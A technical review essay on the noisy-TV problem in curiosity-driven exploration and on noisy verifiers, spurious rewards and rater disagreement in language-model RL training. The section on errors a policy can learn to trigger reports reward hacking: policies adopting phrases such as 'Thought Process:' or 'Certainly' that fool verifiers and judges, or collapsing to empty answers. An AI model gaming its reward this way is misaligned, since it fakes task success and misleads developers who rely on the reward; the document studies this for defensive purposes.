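An agent that avoids unknown odds also passes up chances to learn about them. Curiosity methods instead encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward when the agent meets something it predicts badly. The bonus helps when real rewards are rare, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. But pure noise is also hard to predict, so a bonus that doesn't distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty can keep an agent in front of a noise source indefinitely. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but most have failed in at least one test.

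### Prediction error as a reward

A curious agent trains a world model, a network that predicts the next observation $s'$ from the current state and action. In the simplest version, the bonus is the squared error of this prediction. If the model predicts $f$, the average bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s'-f)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(s') + \big(\mathbb{E}[s']-f\big)^2$$

Training shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the variance of the observation itself. Suppose a television shows 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for every pixel is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2, so the total squared error is 50 on every visit. A wall with a fixed pattern of 200 pixels may start with the same error, but the bonus falls to zero as the model learns the pattern, and the agent then gets a larger bonus from watching the television.

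Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace this "noisy-TV problem" back to 1991. That year Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error. In a second paper he proposed rewarding a decrease in the error instead, because unpredictable events would trap an agent rewarded for the error itself. In 2018 Burda and colleagues tested a later fix, in which the model predicts only features of the observation that the agent can affect. This should exclude the noise from a television that is always on, but when they gave the agent a remote control, so that its own actions produced the noise, it got trapped again.

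Such traps also occur in ordinary games. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a car robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. An agent rewarded only by this feature-based curiosity kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

### Two rooms, five bonuses

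A small example shows how the main bonuses differ. Two rooms each display a number. The learnable room always shows 1, and the noisy room shows 1 or −1 with equal probability. An ensemble of world models starts with predictions that average 0 and have a variance of 1. After each visit, every model moves its prediction for that room a tenth of the way towards the number shown. The table gives the average bonus for the sixth visit to each room, with error measured from the ensemble's average prediction.

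| Bonus | Learnable room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.349 | 1.034 |
| Squared error minus the true noise variance | 0.349 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Fall in error, measured on a new number | 0.066 | −0.003 |
| Fall in error, measured on the number just learned from | 0.066 | 0.197 |

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error favours the noisy room. If the bonus is instead based on disagreement between models, the agent gets the same bonus in each room, because each visit brings the models' predictions closer together by the same proportion, whatever the number was. The agent then doesn't get stuck in the noisy room, but it splits its visits evenly between the rooms until the bonus fades.

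Measuring progress on the number the model has just seen gives the opposite ranking to measuring it on a new number. Each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the number just seen, so the squared error on that number falls by 19% even if the number was random. A bonus equal to this drop is 0.19 times the raw squared error, so it leads to the same trap. A new number is a fair test because moving towards one random number doesn't help to predict the next.

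### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the world model predict a variance $v$ for each element of the next observation, along with its mean $\mu$. The agent's bonus is the squared error minus $\eta$ times the sum of these variances. To learn $v$, the network minimises

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{v} + \lambda \log v$$

for each element. If the average squared error is $e$, the minimum is at $v = e/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted variance therefore approaches the whole current error, including the part the model could still learn to remove. With $\eta = 1$ as well, a learnable transition earns a bonus only while the predicted variance lags behind the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove exactly the irreducible part, and that its variance predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar places.

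They tested it in grids of four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise made an agent rewarded for raw error visit far fewer states, but it barely affected the agent with the subtraction. The results depended heavily on $\lambda$. In an early version of the experiment with noise, the agent found 92 new states with $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 5 with $\lambda = 1$. By the formula, $\lambda = 0.1$ makes the best-fitting variance ten times the actual error, so the setting that worked overstated the noise. The researchers also clipped negative bonuses to zero.

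In the video game Mario, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the agent's travel distance from 616 to 1,092 without noise, but reduced it from 715 to 451 with noise. A developer would need to know how noisy the environment is to choose between these settings.

### Disagreement and random targets

An ensemble's disagreement about a noisy television should fade once all its models predict the average picture. This happened in the grid of rooms, where ensembles explored well with and without noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues then gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The ensembles failed there, and in Mario they did even worse with random pixels than with photographs.

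The researchers suggest that disagreement stops working when the trap contains many new states. Each random picture is also an input for the next prediction, so the models keep predicting from inputs they have never seen. They may then disagree because the picture is unfamiliar, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

In random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues also introduced in 2018, one network keeps its random starting weights and a second learns to reproduce its output for each observation. The bonus is the second network's error, and computing it involves no prediction of the future. The same observation always has the same target, so the error falls to zero for anything the agent sees often enough. This method also fails when a television never repeats a picture, and it failed this way in both the rooms and the video games.

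Whether distillation fails depends on what the networks receive as input. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested it on a grid where half of the squares show random pixels. When the networks received the pixels, the agent spent 1.3% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. When they received only the agent's position, the share rose to 52.8%, because positions repeat and the bonus for each one fades. This second version is close to counting visits, and like a count, it does not distinguish learnable squares from random ones.

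*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with a goal-conditioned agent that receives no bonus for novelty. This agent learns a representation of each state and heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. As it explores without finding the goal, the representations of places it has visited become less similar to the goal's, so it moves on. The comparison used a maze with four rooms. In one room, an extra coordinate of the agent's observation took a random value at every step.

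The distillation agent spent about two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent did, even after it had found the goal. This comparison doesn't show how much of that time the noise caused, because it doesn't include how long the distillation agent spends in the same room without the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues also report that the distillation agent covered 91% of the possible states, while the goal-conditioned agent covered 36%. But the random coordinate counts as part of the state, so an agent can raise its coverage by standing still in the noisy room.

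### Rewarding progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revive Schmidhuber's second proposal with a better measurement. Their agent trains an extra network to predict how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

$$\text{predicted earlier log error} - \text{log error on the new observation}$$

The world model has not yet trained on the new observation, so this matches the fair test in the two-room example. Predicting the earlier error also averages out random variation in single observations. With pure noise, the two terms cancel on average once the model has settled.

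Each visit to the learnable room lowers the squared error by 19%. Because the bonus uses the logarithm of the error, it stays at about 0.21 however small the error has become. An agent could therefore keep refining a prediction that is already good enough.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained about the world model's parameters, and that it is zero exactly when there is nothing to gain. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns the larger bonus.

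The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonuses for the two kinds of pair were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, the bonuses took about 400 steps to reach zero, and random pairs earned larger bonuses until then.

Another test used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

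| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage to noise. In the noisy version it led the ensemble by 6 points, but that lead is uncertain because its coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 points between runs, which gives the average of five runs a standard error of about 6.5 points. Without noise, the ensemble was clearly better.

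Results were similar in a three-room 3D maze. Learning progress covered the most states with a flickering wall (1,434 of 2,176) and with noise triggered by the agent's own action (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the episode covered the most, with 1,276. Learning progress must have covered about 1,269, judging from the overall average that Hou and colleagues report. On three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, learning progress had the best score in four of the six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by less than 5% in two of the games and left it almost unchanged in the third.

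### Improvement over the whole history

A model can also forget, because an update that improves its prediction for one square may worsen its predictions for others. A bonus based only on the current square misses this. Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from the fall in error over everything the agent has visited so far. Computing this directly would mean re-testing the model on the agent's entire history at each step, but most of the terms cancel.

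Suppose the model's error for one observation is 0.8 when the agent makes it, 0.5 after the next update and 0.3 at the end of training. The improvements are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, or simply the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the total for all observations is

$$\sum_t \big(\text{error at the time of the visit} - \text{error at the end of training}\big)$$

The agent can therefore use the difference between its current error on an observation and the final error as its bonus. The final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. Ideally, the final error is only the irreducible part. If the agent's network is too small to learn a pattern, the final error also includes the error from missing that pattern, so the bonus steers the agent towards observations its own model can still learn to predict better.

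Setting the final error in this formula to zero gives Schmidhuber's reward for raw error, and replacing it with the error just after the next update gives his reward for one-step progress. The critic also learns from this post-update error, but averages it over many visits and over similar squares. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves a small bias, because the model has just moved towards the observation it is tested on. In the noisy room in the earlier example, the critic's estimate would settle near 0.85 instead of the true value of 1.

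The main experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each of the 450 squares in the left half showed its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the squares in the right half showed new random pixels on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's average error on the learnable squares, where error is the square root of the summed squared pixel errors. Predicting 1/2 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07. The results are averages over five runs.

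| Bonus | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| Distillation, from pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Distillation, from position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, one table entry per square | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise level subtracted | 1.74 | 95.3% |

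The agent rewarded for raw error learned nothing useful about the left half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did worse than a random walk, which would be expected if the model's error falls on random pixels it has just trained on. The neural critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the patterns, so the bias was small here. With the neural critic, the error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for distillation from position.

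In Bhaskara and Wang's experiment, the visit-counting agent did poorly even though it spent more time in the learnable half of the grid than the random walk did. Their figures therefore don't support their explanation that it wasted time on noisy squares. The table-based critic spent less time in the learnable half than the random walk and still ended with a lower error, so which squares an agent visits, and how evenly, must also matter. The random walk did well partly because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins one step from the start. The critic has not yet been tested on realistic images.

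### When noise did little harm

In several experiments, noise did little damage even to agents that weren't modified to handle it. In Bank Heist, most of the other curiosity methods that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried were largely unaffected by the moving banks, although they didn't explore especially well. In the four-room maze, the distillation agent reached the goal in 90% of episodes without noise, and noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-conditioned agent. The distillation agent also received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its curiosity bonus. That reward, which an agent driven only by curiosity would lack, may have limited the damage.

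*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that covered every state of a 256 by 256 grid containing a noisy region. The agent learns to match each state and action with states that came later in the same run, and it receives a high bonus when the match is poor. Noise that changes independently at every step doesn't help with the matching, so training doesn't favor including it in the learned representation. The test compared the agent only with the maximum possible coverage, so it doesn't show whether the noise would have trapped other methods. The argument also wouldn't apply to a television that keeps each random picture on screen for a minute, because the picture would help match a state with later ones and the representation might come to include it.

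### Counting the noise against a sample

Curiosity bonuses reward learning whether or not it is useful, so even a perfect one could send an agent to memorise wallpaper. Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, compares what the agent learns from an action with what the action costs. In its simplest form, the agent picks the action with the lowest value of

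$$\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{I(a)}$$

where $\Delta(a)$ is the reward the agent expects to lose by not taking the best action, and $I(a)$ is the information it expects to gain. If both beliefs and noise are normally distributed, $I(a)$ is the priority that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give to stored experiences, $\tfrac12\log(1+\text{reducible variance}/\text{irreducible variance})$.

Suppose two unfamiliar options each have an expected loss of 0.5 and a reducible variance of 1, but the noise variance of the rewards is 1 for the quiet option and 9 for the noisy one. One try of the quiet option gives 0.347 units of information, and one try of the noisy option gives 0.053. The ratios of squared expected loss to information are 0.72 and 4.75, so the agent tries the quiet option, and would do so even if that option's expected loss were 1.28. Thompson sampling, with equal beliefs about the two averages,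 would try both options equally often, although the noisy one takes nine times as many samples to estimate its average equally well.

Nikolov and colleagues adapted the rule to deep networks in 2019. They estimated the reducible part from the disagreement among several value estimates, and the irreducible part from the variance of a learned return distribution. Any errors in that distribution therefore affect the rule. If a network underestimates the noise of an option, the agent will expect too much information from it and keep choosing it, as it would a noisy television. In Prasad's tests on small games, most of the largest predicted differences in risk were false, which suggests that this is a practical concern. An option that gives the same reward on its first few tries can also look noiseless, which makes the formula's information gain infinite. An implementation therefore needs a lower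 limit on the noise estimate.

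## Noisy verifiers and disagreeing raters in language-model training

The reward in language-model training is noisy, because verifiers mark some answers incorrectly and human raters disagree about which answer is better. Random marking errors mostly slow training down, but errors that depend on the answer can ruin it, because the policy can learn to give the answers that trigger them. Disagreement among raters is harder to classify because it can come from carelessness, indifference or real differences in what people want.

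### Verifiers that make random mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (a false negative). If the true reward $R^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the observed reward $R$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,R^*$$

If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $a = 0.1$ and rejects correct ones with probability $b = 0.2$, a policy that answers half of its questions correctly gets an average reward of 0.45, and one that answers 60% correctly gets 0.52. The better policy gets the higher average as long as $a+b$ is below 1. When $a+b$ equals 1, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its marks carry no information about correctness, and when $a+b$ exceeds 1, the worse policy gets the higher average.

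The same factor applies to training. Adding a constant or zero-mean noise to every reward leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged. A verifier with these error rates therefore gives, on average, 0.7 times the update that a perfect one would give, in the same direction, so the policy needs more steps.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, and many of the experiments with random errors fit this prediction. Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of the training questions, which reduces the factor to 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% when all the marks were right and learned nothing when half were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so the formula doesn't cover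 everything that matters in real training.

The two kinds of error also aren't equally harmful. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues with a factor of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct marks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards could explain such a difference on hard problems. Suppose only 5% of answers are correct. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, the verifier accepts 71.5% of all answers, and the standard deviation is 0.45. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, it accepts 1.5%, and the standard deviation is 0.12. In both cases, correct answers receive 0.3 more reward than wrong ones on average, but the division changes this advantage to 0.66 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

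### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction inverts the formula for the observed reward:

$$\hat R = \frac{R-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A correct answer, which the verifier accepts 80% of the time, averages exactly 1, and a wrong answer exactly 0. Dividing by 0.7 also roughly doubles the variance, and dividing by 0.1 would multiply it by 100.

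The forward correction avoids the division and requires only $b$. It gives each accepted answer a weight of $b$ and each rejected one a weight of $b-1$. The weight then averages 0 for correct answers and $-(1-a-b)$ for wrong ones, so on average the update only makes wrong answers less probable.

| Verifier's mark | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
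| Rejected | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |

These columns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. The forward correction subtracts 0.8 from each uncorrected reward, and the backward correction subtracts 0.1 and then multiplies by 1.43. So neither correction changes the direction of the expected update in a plain policy gradient. By Cai and colleagues' own formula, the uncorrected gradient is wrong only in size, although they call it biased. They point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel any correction of this form, so they feed the corrected numbers into the update directly. Their corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected ones in normalisation too.

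In the main test with real errors, a rule-based checker marked the answers. A small language model, TinyV, then rechecked some of the rejected ones, and the share it overturned gave the estimate of $b$. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks. "Rule plus appeals" means that TinyV's verdicts replaced the checker's for the answers it rechecked, without any correction to the update.

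| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Rule plus appeals | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every model. This gain probably did not come from undoing the checker's errors. Appeals repair wrong rejections one by one, yet they lowered the average for three of the four models, though TinyV's own false positives may have contributed to the drop. In a separate test with artificial noise, the forward correction also worked about as well with wrong values of $b$, between 0.1 and 0.3, as would be expected if $b$ only sets the constant to subtract. The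 change in normalisation may account for much of the gain.

Another test made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% after uncorrected training, which was lower than the untrained model, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Shifting and rescaling the rewards can't remove an error that depends on format, so this result also suggests that the corrections helped for some reason other than their model of the errors.

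### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A rule-based checker gives the same answer the same mark every time. Its false-negative rate is an average over the answers a policy gives. The uncertainty about its marks is therefore largely reducible, and a policy reduces it during training. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put their final answers in the box a checker looked for, and others that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

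Learning about false positives is more dangerous. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its problems, and in 1% of its answers it writes a phrase that the verifier always accepts instead of a solution. The verifier accepts only about 2.5% of wrong answers. But the phrase gets a reward of 1, while an attempt at a solution gets 0.6 on average, so every update makes the phrase more probable. If the verifier accepted the phrase only half the time, its average reward would be 0.5, and training would make it rarer.

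Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks. When the verifier also accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. They found that the damage followed the trigger's extra reward multiplied by how often the policy initially used it.

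Language models that act as judges have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi report, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. In the runs that collapsed, the model had found the weakness early, mostly within about 170 steps, so the judge's average error rate before training would not have predicted the outcome of any particular run.

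Wrong answer keys can also do harm that random errors don't, even if the policy can't trigger them at will. When Zhu and colleagues replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the problems changed and by 9.8 points with all of them changed. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. This fits the algebra, since shifting or rescaling the reward can't change which answer earns it.

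The remedies that worked changed the verifier. When researchers fine-tuned a judge on the phrases that had fooled it, its false positives during training, averaged over ten runs, fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge 9–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfectly accurate verifier at regular intervals. They had to use it every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

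### Training on coin tosses

If a verifier tosses a fair coin for each answer, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the expected policy-gradient update is zero. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

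Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the probability of each token (a word or part of one) before it collects new answers. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its gains, although its losses still stop at 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to make common tokens more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, they made the model solve problems more often in the style of computer code, which happens to work well for this model.

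A later paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculation problems. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning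 towards retrieving stored answers.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave models random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts. They conclude that random rewards can improve performance in a narrow domain where the model already tends to answer correctly, but make outputs more random and reduce ability when the prompts are broad. The two sets also differ in size, so breadth alone may not explain the difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

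These explanations are compatible, and it is still unclear how much each contributed to the original gain. They all attribute the improvement to abilities the model already had, since random rewards contain nothing to learn. A policy can also change even when its expected update is zero, because single runs drift and clipping makes the drift uneven. To show that a noisy verifier taught a model something, a developer needs a comparison run with random rewards.

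### What disagreement among raters encodes

For questions without a checkable answer, developers usually fit a reward model to raters' votes with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}$$

If 70% of raters prefer $A$, the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% agreement the gap is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. Disagreement is therefore part of the signal, because if raters always agreed, the votes would show which answer is better but not by how much, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

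Each vote stays unpredictable, but more votes improve the estimate of the gap. If seven of ten raters prefer $A$, the standard error of the gap is about 0.69, nearly as large as the gap itself. If 700 of 1,000 do, it is about 0.07. In practice a pair of answers often gets only one vote, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

The policy receives a score for each answer. Whether any of the raters' disagreement survives in its behaviour depends on a penalty that most developers add, which keeps the policy close to the model they started from. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to

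$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose that model gives $A$ and $B$ equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives $A$ 70% of the time and so reproduces the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives $A$ 99.98% of the time, although 30% of raters still prefer $B$.

### Indifference or two camps

When raters split evenly between answers $A$ and $B$, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same reward, whatever the cause of the split. The raters may all be indifferent and choose at random, or half may strongly prefer $A$ and the other half $B$ because they differ in politics, expertise or what they want from the answer.

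One vote from each of many anonymous raters can't distinguish these cases for a single pair. Asking the same people twice can. Indifferent raters repeat their first vote half the time. If each camp votes for its favourite 90% of the time, raters repeat their vote with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. (The robot's second sensor worked in the same way.)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, look for the difference without repeated votes. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, for example by predicting the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The probability that $A$ beats $B$ is then the probability that a score drawn for $A$ exceeds one drawn for $B$.

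Comparing the same answer with several others reveals the variance. Suppose a bland answer is worth 0 to every rater, and a divisive one is worth 2 to half of them and −2 to the rest. Against each other, they split the vote evenly. Against an answer worth 1 to everyone, the bland answer loses every vote and the divisive one gets half. Against an answer worth −1 to everyone, the bland answer wins every vote and the divisive one again gets half. No single score can fit a vote share that stays at one half against both a better and a worse answer, but a wide distribution of scores can.

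A developer can then choose how to use the spread, for instance by basing the policy's reward on a low percentile of the scores, so that answers some raters strongly dislike earn less reward. The method doesn't identify the camps, because the vote shares would be the same if every rater found the divisive answer confusing and chose at random. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate uncertainty, classifies methods that predict a mean and a variance as estimating aleatoric uncertainty. These methods also don't indicate how sure the reward model is of those predictions.

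### Reward models that know less than they predict

*RewardUQ* evaluates estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A common method puts several small networks on top of one language model and uses their disagreement to set an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Suppose answer $A$ has a reward of 1.0 ± 0.3 and answer $B$ has 0.2 ± 0.3. The predicted share of votes for $A$ is 69%, with bounds of 55% and 80%.

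The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so two networks could agree on every comparison while one scores every answer 3 points higher than the other, which would look like great uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensemble with a penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. In its experiments, the quality of the estimates depended most on the underlying language model's size and prior training. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for scoring answers, which most earlier work had not done.

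One of *RewardUQ*'s measures counts how often a reward model is confidently wrong, meaning the two intervals don't overlap but the rater chose the lower-scored answer. A reward model that predicted the 70% vote exactly would be confident and count as wrong 30% of the time. The measure therefore mixes the reward model's errors with disagreement that no reward model could remove. *RewardUQ* assesses only the reward models and doesn't pass their uncertainty to a policy.

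Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how a policy could receive it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on rater votes.) They replace the distribution of possible rewards for an answer with its entropic risk measure, where $1/\beta$ sets the degree of caution:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

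Three rules that developers already use with ensembles are special cases of this formula. It approaches the average score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

The rules can give very different results when the reward models in the ensemble disagree. For example, if eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

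| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Average minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives the answer a much lower reward than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as the default for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to outliers. But the variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%.

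They present the size of the uncertainty penalty as a principled choice, because $\beta$ is also the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and that they set them equal for simplicity. Their Bayesian derivation gives the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises the reward. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish whether uncertainty should lower or raise the reward, and the paper has no experiments that might. Like other risk measures, the formula treats disagreement among raters and a shortage of data alike, unless the developer has removed one of them beforehand. Either way, the policy receives only a lower score, with no indication of whether the answer was mediocre or its quality was merely uncertain.

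In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) has the agent lower its score for an action when an ensemble of value networks disagrees about it and, separately, when annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. This is weak evidence about language models because the experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators. None of the nine comparison methods was designed to use disagreement among annotators. The method also assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where one of these kinds of disagreement is high. That assumption can fail in one of the paper's own examples, a cleaning robot that hides rubbish. If all the annotators see a tidy room, they agree, and the agent doesn't discount the reward.

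### Uncertainty that decides what to label

Uncertainty estimates can also shape the training data without entering the reward. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty. For each prompt, each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best of 20 candidate answers. If the votes are divided, the method gets a label from an outside judge. If they mostly agree, it uses the ensemble's preference as the label.

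A separate filter discards pairs that look ambiguous by nature. It calculates the entropy of each member's predicted vote and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. A single prediction exceeds that threshold when its vote share is between 29% and 71%. If every member predicts 70% agreement, the entropy is 0.61, so the filter narrowly excludes the pair. The policy learns only from the winner and loser of each remaining pair, not from either uncertainty estimate.

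In tests on two small models with three runs each, AERO reached higher win rates than three other methods with the same number of outside labels. The outside judge was itself a reward model, so the tests don't show how the filter would handle real disagreement between people. It would drop evenly split pairs whether the raters were indifferent or held opposing preferences. It could also drop pairs that are unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. If every member of the ensemble predicts 50% because none has learned anything about such answers, the average entropy is at its maximum and the method discards the pair, even though labeling it would be most useful.

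In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) seek labels for predictions similar to those AERO discards. Their reward model judges single steps in mathematical solutions. They request a label when the ensemble disagrees or when its average prediction is uncertain, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone, and with half of the labels the method matched training on all the data. The subject matter may explain the difference from AERO. A mathematical step is normally either right or wrong, so a prediction of 50% mostly reflects information the reward model lacks and a label can supply, whereas a label on a matter of taste may only reflect which raters were asked.

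### Answering in more than one way

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent unsure of the reward should vary its answers. Its method, ROSA, draws a reward function at random from a set of plausible ones, samples several answers from the policy, and counts only the answer that scores highest under that function.

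Suppose half of the users want answer $A$ and half want $B$, and an answer earns 1 if it suits the user and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives one answer, it averages 0.5 whatever it does. With two independent draws, each of which is $A$ with probability $p$, the chance that at least one suits the user is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + \tfrac12\big(1-p^2\big) = \tfrac12 + p(1-p)$$

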